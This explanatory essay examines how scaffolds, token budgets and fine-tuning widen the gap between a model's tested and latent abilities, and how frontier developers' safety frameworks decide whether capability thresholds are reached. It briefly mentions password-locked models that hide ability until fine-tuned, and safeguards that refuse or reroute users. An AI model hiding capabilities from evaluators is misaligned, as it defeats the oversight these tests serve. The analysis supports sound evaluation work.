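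The ability behind such a result belongs to 10,000 agents with several days to work and a way to check proofs. Saying that the model can solve the problem would be misleading, because it suggests that anyone could ask it and get a proof. The model still matters, since random text would never produce a proof and a weaker model might not either. The swap test here would be to run the same number of agents on an older model, which few people outside the largest developers could afford.

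### More tokens, higher scores

Most tests stop a model long before it has used that much computing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, spent much of 2026 measuring what models can do beyond those limits. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March, AISI raised the limit on its hacking tests to 50 million tokens per attempt. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. The average attempt cost around $10, which ordinary users could have afforded.

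Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. Newer models gained more than older ones in the same type of scaffold, so the ability to use a large budget comes at least partly from the model. AISI says it can't give exact shares for the model and the scaffold, and judging by the Naptime scores, an exact split may not exist.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* varied the model and the token budget. On a simulated 32-step attack with a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%.

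A fixed token budget also limits the length of the tasks an agent can complete in a test. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take: thousands for a minute of human work, millions for an hour and billions for a week. AISI estimated the length of hacking task, measured in human working time, that the best models complete 80% of the time. The estimate was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Progress over the past year also looked about 60% faster with the larger budget.

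More tokens don't help on every benchmark. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the token budgets of several benchmarks well above their usual levels. Scores rose by about 12 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, and by about as much on FrontierMath, though the FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems. The gain was about 0.3 points on the programming test SWE-Bench Pro, which already had a large budget, and on a medical test with a small one.

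Some of these gains depended on an answer key, which a user with a new question wouldn't have. The models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with feedback on whether each answer was right, and 8.3 points without it. Even without this feedback, an attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was correct. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks.

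The hacking results are also becoming outdated. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by May 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in AISI's suite of short hacking tests, even with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. These tests are now too easy for those models to show what a larger budget would add.

The choice of model still matters on harder tests. FrontierML, a benchmark from October 2026, gives an agent 12 hours and a budget for computing and data to complete machine learning tasks. EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5's score rose from 45.4 to 52.4 when the budget went from $10 to $50, and reached 58.8 at $200. Going from $10 to $200 raised Kimi K3.1 Pro's score only from 25.5 to 29.6. Even with $200, Kimi scored well below Opus with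 $10, so the choice of model mattered more than the budget on this test. But the agents could also spend the money on training new models, in which case the system doing the task at the end is no longer the one that started it.

### When two models swap places

Since a score depends on the budget, testers should report a curve that shows the success rate at each budget. A single score is one point on that curve, and the model that scores higher at one budget may score lower at another. Suppose Model A solves 40% of the tasks in a benchmark with 1 million tokens per task and gains 3 percentage points with each doubling, while Model B starts at 25% and gains 6 points. The two models tie at 55% with 32 million tokens per task, and Model B leads at larger budgets.

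| Tokens per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 40% | 25% |
| 4 million | 46% | 37% |
| 16 million | 52% | 49% |
| 64 million | 58% | 61% |

The curves cross after five doublings, at 32 million tokens, where both models solve 55%. Anyone who tested only at 1 million tokens would conclude that A is much more capable. If the capability threshold is 50%, as it was for Model M, neither model reaches it with 4 million tokens, only A does with 16 million, and both do with 64 million. If a policy sets a threshold of 50% without specifying a token budget, it's unclear which of these results counts.

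In the Naptime experiments, which of two models scored higher depended on the number of attempts. On the corrected memory tests, Gemini 1.5 Flash beat the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro by 0.28 to 0.22 with one attempt. With 20 attempts, Pro led by 0.58 to 0.47.

The ranking can also depend on whether the budget is measured in tokens or dollars. If B's tokens cost a quarter as much as A's, the same money buys four times as many, and the curves then cross when A has 2 million tokens and B has 8 million, with both at 43%. Dollars are better for estimating what an attacker could afford, but prices fall, so a curve drawn in dollars goes out of date even if the models don't change.

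A curve also shows whether the test stopped too early. If it is still rising at the largest budget, the last score is only a minimum. If it has gone flat, a larger budget will probably not help, though a different scaffold might, because every scaffold has its own curve. The security firm Irregular, which worked with AISI on the March study, suggests choosing a budget by calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This figure is high for small budgets, because short attempts rarely succeed, and it rises again once the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget where it is lowest is the cheapest way to get a success, but a well-funded attacker may be willing to spend far more.

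## How large the gap is and how it is measured

A larger token budget is only one way to raise a model's score, and the elicitation gap depends on all of them. For a model with fixed weights and a given benchmark,

elicitation gap = (score under the best elicitation) − (score in the test).

The "best" score a model could reach has to be defined within a limit, such as everything a user could do for $10,000 without changing the weights, because unlimited fine-tuning could teach the model almost anything. Even within a limit, nobody can try every prompt and scaffold, so testers use the best score found so far. That score can't be higher than the true best, so the gap they observe is a lower bound. For Model M, the observed gap was zero in March, when nobody had tried a second method, and 30 points in September. The only sure upper limit comes from the benchmark's maximum score. M scored 30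 out of 100, so its gap can't exceed 70.

Luck can make even the lower bound too high. If someone tries 50 prompts on the same 100 tasks and reports the best score, the top prompt's lead is probably partly due to chance. Running that prompt again on new tasks fixes this.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Gaps in points are hard to compare, since 10 points may be a small improvement on one benchmark and a huge one on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert them to a common unit, the amount of extra training computing that would have produced the same improvement. They call it the compute-equivalent gain and calculate it in four steps:

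1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of computing C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure its score with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training computing a model would need to reach the higher score without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The third step is the hard one, because nobody trains a large model just to find out. Researchers estimate C′ from the scores of models that already exist. Suppose those scores rise by 10 points with each tenfold increase in training computing. A technique that adds 7 points is then worth seven-tenths of a tenfold increase, and its gain is 10^(7/10), or about 5. In general,

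compute-equivalent gain = 10^(g/s),

where g is the number of points the technique adds and s is the number of points that a tenfold increase in training computing adds.

Davidson and colleagues applied this method to a technique that trains a checking model on feedback about each step of a math solution, instead of only the final answer. The technique added about 8 points. A model with roughly 200 times as much pre-training had scored 20 points higher, so the technique's gain was equivalent to increasing pre-training by a factor of 200^(8/20), or about 8.

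More often, the researchers looked for a small model with an enhancement that beat a large model without it. For example, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each math problem, and a second model picked the best. This system beat the 175-billion-parameter version, which had taken about 26 times as much computing to train, so the enhancement helped at least as much as a 26-fold increase in training computing.

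Their survey covers five kinds of enhancement. The table gives one example of each.

| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Computing per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts, math and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | over 9 on several benchmarks | none | up to 10 times as much |
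| Scaffolding | A program that has the model explore and test several courses of action | over 10 on a programming test | none | about 80 times as much |
| Choosing among solutions | A second model that picks the best of 100 | over 26 on a math test | about 0.05% | about 200 times as much |
| Better data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | about 5 on science, over 67 on math | about 10% | unchanged |

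Most of the enhancements had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. According to Epoch AI, a research group that took part in the study, some enhancements improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training computing would, at less than 1% of the cost (Epoch AI's summary, under the same title). That cost covers only the one-time computing, not staff time or the extra computing for each answer, which can be large.

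Davidson and colleagues estimate that the computing used to train GPT-4 cost around $50 million. The cheapest fine-tuning in their survey cost less than $5,000. Thousands of people could therefore afford to improve a leading model, even though only a few companies can train one.

### Where the measure breaks down

Gains vary widely by task. The model with the calculator and search engine also had a translation tool, but translated no better than before. OpenAI's early instruction tuning produced a gain of over 3,900 at following instructions but none on many standard benchmarks.

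A high gain may also mean only that more training computing does little for the task. In the example above, a 7-point improvement counted as a gain of 5 because a tenfold increase in training added 10 points. If the tenfold increase added 5 points, the same technique would have a gain of 25, and if it added 1 point, the gain would be 10 million. Davidson and colleagues got a gain of 1.2 million for one combination of techniques on a math benchmark, which they took as a sign that their formula didn't fit. The measure has no meaning for tasks that no model can do without tools, such as looking something up on a live website.

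The gain also depends on the model's size and training. Chain of thought did not help the smallest models, so its gain there was 1 or less. The estimate of 9 came from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had too little training for its size. This made extra computing look less useful than it was, and chain of thought more useful. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains on a later family of models.

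The gains from different techniques also can't simply be multiplied. Two techniques with a gain of 5 each would have a combined gain of 25 only if their benefits didn't overlap. Taking the most common of 100 answers and having a second model pick the best of 100 both help with problems that the model sometimes gets right, so using both may add little over using one. Davidson and colleagues suspected that returns diminish in this way but found few studies that tested techniques both separately and together. They warned that researchers tend to publish results on the benchmarks where their own technique does best.

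### METR's test with GPT-4

METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI agents, ran several versions of GPT-4 on the same 195 tasks, which included programming, repairing servers and answering research questions. In a simple scaffold, the base model completed 5% of the tasks, and the post-trained version that OpenAI released in June 2023 completed 30%. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold raised the score by about the same amount.

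METR then tried to improve on the June version. It rewrote the prompts, added tools for browsing and editing files, and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to pick the best of eight possible actions at each step. The score rose 8 points to 38%, but each score had a margin of error of about 6 points, and the gain was not statistically significant. If the errors were independent, the true gain could be anything from zero to about 16 points.

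METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve a model dramatically once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent. It is easier to make a model perform worse, and two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same model.

The estimates could be wrong in either direction. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so its 5% score was probably too low, which would exaggerate the gain from OpenAI's post-training. METR also picked tasks of a difficulty likely to show differences between these agents. But it could fine-tune GPT-4 only with the limited methods in OpenAI's public service, and it skipped some obvious techniques, such as training on human demonstrations. The tasks also weren't designed to test dangerous abilities. OpenAI may have done less to bring those out, which would leave more room to improve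 them.

### A forecast of tenfold a year

A developer that publishes a model's weights also needs to know how much other people will improve the model in later years. Lifland, Becker and Campos made a rough estimate of this for SaferAI, an AI risk assessment organization, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*. They started with the techniques in Davidson and colleagues' survey, added several more, adjusted each technique's gain to a guess for an "average task", and ordered the techniques by publication date.

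To combine the five kinds, they ranked them by total gain and discounted all but the largest:

total gain = G₁ × G₂^0.6 × G₃^0.36 × G₄^0.216 × G₅^0.13.

The discount raises each total to an exponent, with each exponent being 0.6 times the previous one. The latest totals were 169 for data, 161 for choosing among solutions, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. Multiplying these totals gives about 860 million without the discount and about 45,000 with it.

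By this method, the total had grown about tenfold a year. But the result depends heavily on the discount factor. With a factor of 0.3 instead of 0.6, growth was about fourfold a year, and with 0.8 it was about fortyfold. Lifland and colleagues called their choice of 0.6 arbitrary and asked readers not to take the tenfold figure too seriously. They had very little evidence about how techniques combine. In one case, two scaffolds with separate gains of about 4 and 400 had a combined gain of about 1,850, slightly more than their product.

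They also expected progress on any single model to slow eventually. They wrote that it would be practically impossible to make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming with enhancements alone. They came to doubt the measure itself, and recommended that future work mostly track raw scores.

### How these expectations have fared

Six months after METR's study, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) compares o1 with GPT-4o, the model it was probably built on. On a set of hard science questions, the compute-equivalent gain was about 9. Across several tests and pairs of models, it ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more compute to train.

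Epoch AI considers these numbers highly uncertain, partly because it had to guess which models came from which. In the Claude models it examined, about half of the gain came from the training and half from thinking longer before answering.

GPT-4o had already been through competent post-training, so METR's conclusion was too pessimistic about what a developer could still achieve. The conclusion is more accurate for outsiders, because METR could not train the weights freely as OpenAI could and had to work mostly with prompts, tools and a limited fine-tuning service.

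Lifland and colleagues' forecast is harder to check. A gain of about tenfold from a single technique fits a rate of tenfold a year, but their forecast covered all techniques combined on one fixed model. They also counted only enhancements that cost up to 10% as much as the original training, and reasoning training may have cost more than that. Training and enhancement have since become even harder to tell apart. For GPT-5, OpenAI focused on scaling up the post-training of a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

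Estimates of "algorithmic progress" can't show how large the gap is, because they measure how much less computing new models need to reach a given level. Much of that reduction comes from better pre-training, which nobody can add to an old model. The estimates also disagree. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of about 3 to 4 times a year, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an estimate of 60 times.

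### Is the gap growing or shrinking?

Some researchers think current models have a large and possibly growing stock of unused ability, often called an overhang. Companies start on the next model before they have explored the current one, and far more work goes into improving the newest models than into studying old ones. Two years after GPT-3's release, people were still finding out what it could do. Skeptics ask for an example of something useful that today's models could do with better elicitation. Those who believe in the overhang reply that nobody could have listed today's methods three years ago either, so a lack of examples proves little. If they are right, a model may be far past a capability threshold by the time any test shows that the threshold was reached.

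Others think the gap has stayed the same or shrunk since GPT-4. In their view, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers now draws out abilities systematically, whereas hobbyists did so for GPT-3 by trial and error, so little easily reached ability should remain on such tasks. When current models fail to fix a difficult bug, the cause seems to be shallow reasoning more than a bad prompt. Using much more compute on each answer would help, but perhaps only as much as waiting 6 to 12 months for a better model.

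This second group is less sure about messy tasks, such as running a small business, where success is hard to check and developers have done less training. As a cautious upper limit, they suggest assuming that better elicitation could make a model do as well on messy tasks as it already does on checkable ones. Nobody has a good way to match the two kinds of task for difficulty, which this comparison requires.

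Some evidence suggests that the gap is shrinking in programming. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares the best scaffolds with a minimal one on SWE-bench, a programming benchmark. The best scaffolds had their largest advantage in late 2024, when they raised the average success rate by almost 40%, and that advantage has since shown signs of narrowing. AISI cautions that the benchmark may have become too easy, or that scaffold builders may not have caught up with the newest models.

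In hacking tests, by contrast, the gap has probably grown when the test is held fixed, even though software can check the answers. This is because newer models gain more from larger token budgets than older ones do. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), AISI kept a simple scaffold and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task so that it could compare models over time. It acknowledges that this understates what the models can do, and expects results on its simulated attacks to keep improving even beyond 100 million tokens.

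The dispute is therefore partly about which budget to count. In mathematics and programming, the case for a small gap is fairly strong at the budgets developers use in training, but much weaker at a hundred times those budgets.

Epoch AI found that reasoning models did essentially no better than their predecessors on about 10% of the benchmarks it examined, including writing fiction and guessing where a photograph was taken. The models may lack further ability at such messy tasks, or the training may not have brought it out.

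A better test would hold models fixed, as Lifland and colleagues proposed for their own experiments. Researchers could save one leading model from each year and retest it 12 months later with the best methods then available, at the same cost per task. Each model should start at about the same score, say 30%, because a model that already scores 95% can't gain more than 5 points. If the 2024 model gained 20 points in its first year, the 2025 model 12 and the 2026 model 6, that would be good evidence that the gap is shrinking.

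Researchers would need to run this separately on checkable and messy tasks. Large gains on both would support the first group, and large gains on messy tasks alone would support the second. On the messy tasks, they should also try fine-tuning on a few good examples, which was enough to unlock most of the password-locked models. Small gains on both kinds of task would be harder to interpret, because researchers might not have found a good method yet.

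### Old models in published research

Many academic papers test models that are already out of date, which is a further problem for people who learn about AI from them. For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched 112,303 records from 2022 to early 2026 and found 18,574 papers that tested language models on applied tasks, many of them in medicine. They used an AI model to sort and code the papers and checked a sample by hand.

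One analysis of 12,668 papers compared the highest-scoring model each paper had tested with the best model publicly available at the time. It measured the gap on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale and sets GPT-5 at 150. The median gap was 10.45 points, and it grew by 4.07 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

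The size of this distance is uncertain because fewer than one in five of the papers available in full gave the date of their tests. For most of the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median distance was only 3.52 points. This may be partly because researchers who report dates are more careful to use recent models. But if most tests took place earlier than assumed, the larger figure is too high, because it compares some models with models that didn't exist when the tests were run.

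These distances are between different models, so they aren't elicitation gaps. But the papers omit much of what a reader would need to judge the elicitation. Among those that tested reasoning models, only 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts stated whether reasoning was switched on. Yet Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of all the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general. They give a hypothetical example of a study that tests GPT-4o mini without reasoning or tools and concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis.

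Several small shortfalls can add up to a large one. If nine features of a test, such as the choice of model, the tools and the prompt, each preserve 90% of the best possible performance, only 39% is left. This calculation assumes that the features act independently, but Gringras and Salahshoor note that in practice one can partly make up for another. They propose a 13-item checklist for authors that covers the exact model, the test date and the settings.

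Gringras and Salahshoor also caution that a paper which tested an old model may still have reached the right conclusion, since the best current model, with reasoning and tools, might fail the same task. They didn't rerun any of the tests, so they don't know how often that would happen.

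## Whether a level is reached at latent or at demonstrated capability

Two people can agree on every score Model M has ever received and still disagree about whether it had reached the threshold of 50 in March, because "reached" can mean several things. The four meanings that matter most here lead to different answers for M.

| Standard | A model reaches the level when | Model M in March |
|---|---|---|
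| Demonstrated | someone has shown it performing at that level | Not reached |
| Latent | some elicitation would get it there, whether or not anyone has tried it | Reached |
| Accessible | its likely users could get it there within a stated budget | Depends on the users and the budget |
| Rule-out | the evidence no longer excludes that it can perform at that level | Reached |

The first two verdicts are simple. The best result anyone had seen in March was 30, but the same weights would have scored about 60 with the new scaffold, had it existed. (This assumes that the scaffold is a fair elicitation and doesn't contain the answers.)

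The accessible verdict depends on the scaffold's cost and the user's budget. Suppose the scaffold took $20,000 of programming to develop. If the policy counts what a user could do with $50,000, M had reached the level in March. If the policy's limit is $5,000, M reached it in September, when other people could copy the scaffold for almost nothing. One user's budget may also be the wrong figure, because users share what they find. If 300 groups each have an independent 1% chance of finding a good scaffold, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

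Under the rule-out standard, M's developer had to show in March that M could not score 50. It had tried one plain prompt and left a 20-point buffer. The original GPT-3 gained 36 points on MultiArith from better examples alone, so that buffer was little evidence that M could not reach 50. M would therefore have counted as over the level even if nobody had written the scaffold. If the developer had tried several unrelated methods, including fine-tuning, and never got more than 32, it could reasonably, but wrongly, have ruled the level out.

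The latent and accessible standards are about the model and what people could do with it. The other two are about evidence, and they differ in who has the burden of proof. Under the demonstrated standard, whoever claims that the level has been reached must prove it, like the accuser in a criminal trial. The rule-out standard instead requires the developer to show that the level has not been reached, much as a drug maker must show that a medicine is safe before it can be licensed.

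### The case for counting latent ability

The argument for the latent standard has three premises:

1. The harm a model can do depends on what users can get from it, not on what testers got.
2. Users will find better methods while the model is in use.
3. Some releases cannot be undone.

The first premise shows that testers' best score doesn't limit what users can do, but it doesn't establish the latent standard, because an ability nobody ever finds harms nobody. If the only way to get M to score 60 were a prompt that no one will find in a century, M would be as safe as a model that lacked the ability. Defenders of the latent standard have to concede this. They can answer that nobody knows in March which methods people will find by September, so the developer has to count every method that users could realistically discover. But that is the accessible standard.

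Users may also have access to less capability than testers measure. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on biology, it used several scores from an earlier version without safeguards, because refusals were lowering the results. Someone using the public product would have had to get past the refusals and filters to get the same results, though someone with stolen weights might not.

The best evidence for the second premise is still what AI Dungeon players found in GPT-3, while the best evidence against it is METR's attempt to improve on OpenAI's own version of GPT-4, which brought no clear gain. Models are also replaced quickly now. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 ten weeks after Mythos 5.1, so many users switched to the better model before they had explored the old one.

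The reply is that METR's result predates reasoning models and tests with very large token budgets. A criminal also doesn't need the newest model if an older one is capable enough. The premise looks strong for tasks where scores are still rising at the largest token budget tried, but weaker for a model on a private server whose developer has already trained it heavily on the task in question.

The third premise plainly holds for published weights. It can also hold for the leading models on private servers. Their developers can restrict access the same day, but thieves can copy the weights, and a restriction doesn't take back a working attack that a user has already obtained.

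Because a release cannot be undone, there is reason to install safeguards before anyone is sure they are needed. But irreversibility is not evidence that the ability exists. This premise therefore supports using the rule-out standard to decide how to act, but does not support the claim that M had reached 50.

### The case for counting only what someone has shown

The argument for the demonstrated standard also has three premises:

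1. Other people should be able to check a claim about a model.
2. Latent ability has no limit if any elicitation counts.
3. False alarms cost something.

Anyone with M and the new scaffold can rerun the September test. In March, nobody could have checked the claim that a scaffold not yet written would get M to 50, and failed attempts to write one would not have refuted it.

A demonstrated standard is hard to apply to abilities that nobody should demonstrate. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that it would be highly unethical to test from start to finish whether a model can produce and deploy a new biological weapon. Under a strict version of the standard, a model would reach that level only once someone had built the weapon. Defenders of the standard can reply that testers could have the model demonstrate the separate steps, or harmless equivalents, and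 judge the whole ability from those.

That judgment also has to be open to checking, even when it is reassuring. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument with access to some unpublished material and concluded that it did not adequately support that verdict. The risk may still have been very low, but the claim that M is below the level needs checkable support as much as the claim that M has reached it.

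The second premise is correct. Fine-tuning can teach a model Hungarian, and a random typist will produce a proof given enough attempts. If latent capability counted with no limits on fine-tuning or attempts, nearly every model would be over nearly every threshold.

The natural response is to set limits by naming the users, capping the budget and excluding methods that supply the answer. Critics rightly object that these limits determine whether a model reaches the level, and that any particular limit is arbitrary, as the $5,000 and $50,000 budgets for M show. But speed limits are also arbitrary, and they work because drivers know them in advance. An arbitrary budget is harmful mainly when someone picks it after seeing the scores.

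The drawbacks in the third premise are real. When biology safeguards interrupted users of Anthropic's Fable 5, the system switched them to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August update cut these switches by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic expected far fewer switches on everyday questions, such as how to interpret lab results.

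Caution makes sense for a product's filters because missing a weapon is far worse than giving a weaker reply about a blood test. The August update also made the safeguards less of a nuisance without anyone having to decide that the model was harmless. The case for caution is weaker for public statements, because people stop listening to alarms that are usually false. Suppose 10% of models have really reached a level, and a cautious review flags 95% of those and 20% of the rest. Out of 1,000 models, it flags 95 correctly and 180 wrongly, so only about a third of its warnings are right.

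The best arguments for counting latent ability and for counting only demonstrations both favor the accessible standard as the definition of a level, rather than the standards they are meant to defend. The arguments for latent ability are reasons to count what users could realistically obtain, and the arguments for demonstrations are reasons to fix the limits in advance and show the evidence. A developer still has to decide how sure it should be before it acts.

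### Moving the goalposts

People can bend each standard to get the answer they want.

A developer can abuse the demonstrated standard most easily by barely testing its model, since a single plain prompt will demonstrate very little. It can also disqualify successes as they come in. In September, M's developer could say that the score of 60 was "only scaffolding" and that M itself was still at 30. If someone then got 55 with a simpler scaffold, the developer could dismiss that too. This objection is sometimes justified, for example when a calculator in the scaffold does the multiplication. So M's developer should have to support it with a swap test, which would need to show that a weaker model does about as well in the same scaffold.

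The latent standard has the opposite weakness. Someone can claim that M has superb but hidden chemistry skills, and answer every failed test by saying that the right scaffold doesn't exist yet. A company might do this to impress customers, or a critic to frighten the public. The remedy is to require anyone who claims a hidden ability to say what kind of method would reveal it, roughly what it would cost, and by when. If the date passes with no result, others can disregard the claim.

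Under the accessible standard, people can choose the users and the budget to get the verdict they want, or rewrite the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes since the previous report to its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel weapons. Developers have good reasons to revise thresholds, and a vague threshold may need revision. But "below the threshold" may then mean something different in August than it did in February, so a reader comparing the two claims needs both wordings of the threshold.

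Under the rule-out standard, a developer can adopt safeguards as a precaution and never say whether the model crossed the level. Anthropic wrote in the Mythos 5.1 system card that when the right safeguards are already in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has passed a threshold. That is a sensible use of its testers' time, but it leaves the public without a clear record of what the model could do.

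A developer can also rule a level out on too little evidence. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* observes that, for a process with many steps, one missing or doubtful step is enough to conclude that the model is below the level, while concluding that it has reached the level requires evidence about nearly the whole process. This biases assessments toward "not crossed" even when everyone involved is honest.

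### Warnings and achievements

A warning that a model may be dangerous and a boast that it can do something useful are both claims about ability, but being wrong about them has different costs. Let p be the chance that the model has a dangerous ability and that someone will use it, H the harm that safeguards would prevent in that case, and C the cost of the safeguards. Installing them is worthwhile if

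p × H > C, or equivalently p > C/H.

Evidence that amply justifies installing safeguards can fall far short of justifying a purchase. Suppose safeguards cost $10 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm if a model has a dangerous capability. The developer should install them if the probability that the model has it is above 1%, even though a 1% chance wouldn't justify saying that the model has the capability. Suppose also that a company is considering a $10 million contract for a model that will be worth $12 million if it does the job and nothing if it doesn't. The company should sign only if it is more than 83% sure that the model can do the job.

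So the two kinds of claim need different standards of evidence. A developer may guard M as if it had reached 50 while stating that nobody has seen it score above 30, and the two positions are consistent as long as the developer states both.

A company might use whichever standard makes it look better, latent or demonstrated capability, and some announcements are both warnings and advertisements. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, for example, it also told customers that it had an unusually good model. In such cases, the company can base safeguards on what the model might be able to do, but it should get credit only for capabilities that someone has demonstrated.

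### Claude Opus 4 and the safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic faced this choice with Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time had two main sets of protections, AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) for ordinary models and the stricter ASL-3. Anthropic could release a model under ASL-2 only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise, Anthropic had to apply ASL-3 and check that the model didn't need still stronger protections.

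That wording put the burden of proof on Anthropic. A model whose abilities were unclear had to get the same stricter protections as one that had reached the level. Anthropic had determined that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It could not determine this for Opus 4, because results had improved to the point where, as Anthropic later put it, it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons.

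Anthropic therefore released Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025 while stating that it had "not yet determined" whether the model required it. For users, the main change was a set of automatic filters on conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic protected the weights with more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data could leave its systems. Because the weights are such large files, a thief would need a long time to copy them out under this limit. The company reserved the right to remove or adjust the protections if it later found Opus 4 was below the threshold.

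A reader commenting on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that Anthropic treats as if it had. Both have the same safeguards on the day of release, but treating a model as if it had reached ASL-3 is a provisional decision, which Anthropic can reverse and which doesn't commit the company to any statement about the model.

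Precaution also persuades fewer people outside Anthropic. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it admitted that its preset levels had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, and described a "zone of ambiguity" in which models had approached a threshold without clearly passing it. Precaution had worked as a rule for Anthropic. But the company had hoped that thresholds would help companies and governments agree about the risks, and uncertainty about whether a model had crossed a threshold was a weak argument for asking anyone else to act.

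Better tests have not removed the ambiguity. In September 2026, sixteen months after the Opus 4 decision, Anthropic still found it difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes the threshold for known weapons, and it said it had "conservatively treated" its earlier models as having passed.

### What current frameworks count as reaching a level

Anthropic now uses several standards in one document. These are the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), with the standard that each wording resembles most:

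| Threshold | Condition | Closest standard |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | The model has "the ability to significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds | Latent, with the users named |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | A well-resourced team "could" do the work of a scarce specialist with it | Accessible |
| Sabotage by AI systems | It is "plausible" that the systems could carry it out | Rule-out |
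| Automated AI research, first route | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive costs | Accessible |
| Automated AI research, second route | Anthropic will "observe or expect" AI progress at double speed, plausibly because of automation | Demonstrated, or a forecast |

Some of these conditions include the limits that critics of the latent standard ask for. "Competitive costs" means within a factor of five. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares the team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023, so that the baseline doesn't include help from more recent AI.

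None of the four standards covers the case in the last row. "Double speed" means as much progress in one year as two years would normally bring. If a normal year multiplies effective training compute by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in a filing on November 10, 2026 that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". One day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

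Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Outside testers broadly supported the claim about the model. Based on limited access in September, METR (2026) was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed with Anthropic's decision on the model, pointing to METR's later estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9.

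The policy requires an outside review whenever a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that crosses this threshold. The wording leaves unclear whether this requirement applies when the company has crossed the threshold but no single model has.

OpenAI's written standard is close to the accessible one. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, along with the best scaffolds available, to try to approximate everything that the attackers OpenAI has in mind could get from it. When this testing didn't settle the matter for Astra in August 2026, OpenAI acted on the rule-out standard and slowed the release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

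As tests become too easy, more models will end up in Astra's position. Axios also quoted Anthropic admitting that it was less confident in its assessment of the unreleased Model 2 than in earlier assessments. The company's most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as it stood in early 2025, puts an "alert threshold" before each of its critical capability levels. A model that passes the alert threshold may reach the level before the next round of testing. The threshold separates being near a level from having reached it, as the 20-point buffer was supposed to do for M. Testers also give the model scaffolding to assess the kinds of systems people will probably build with it.

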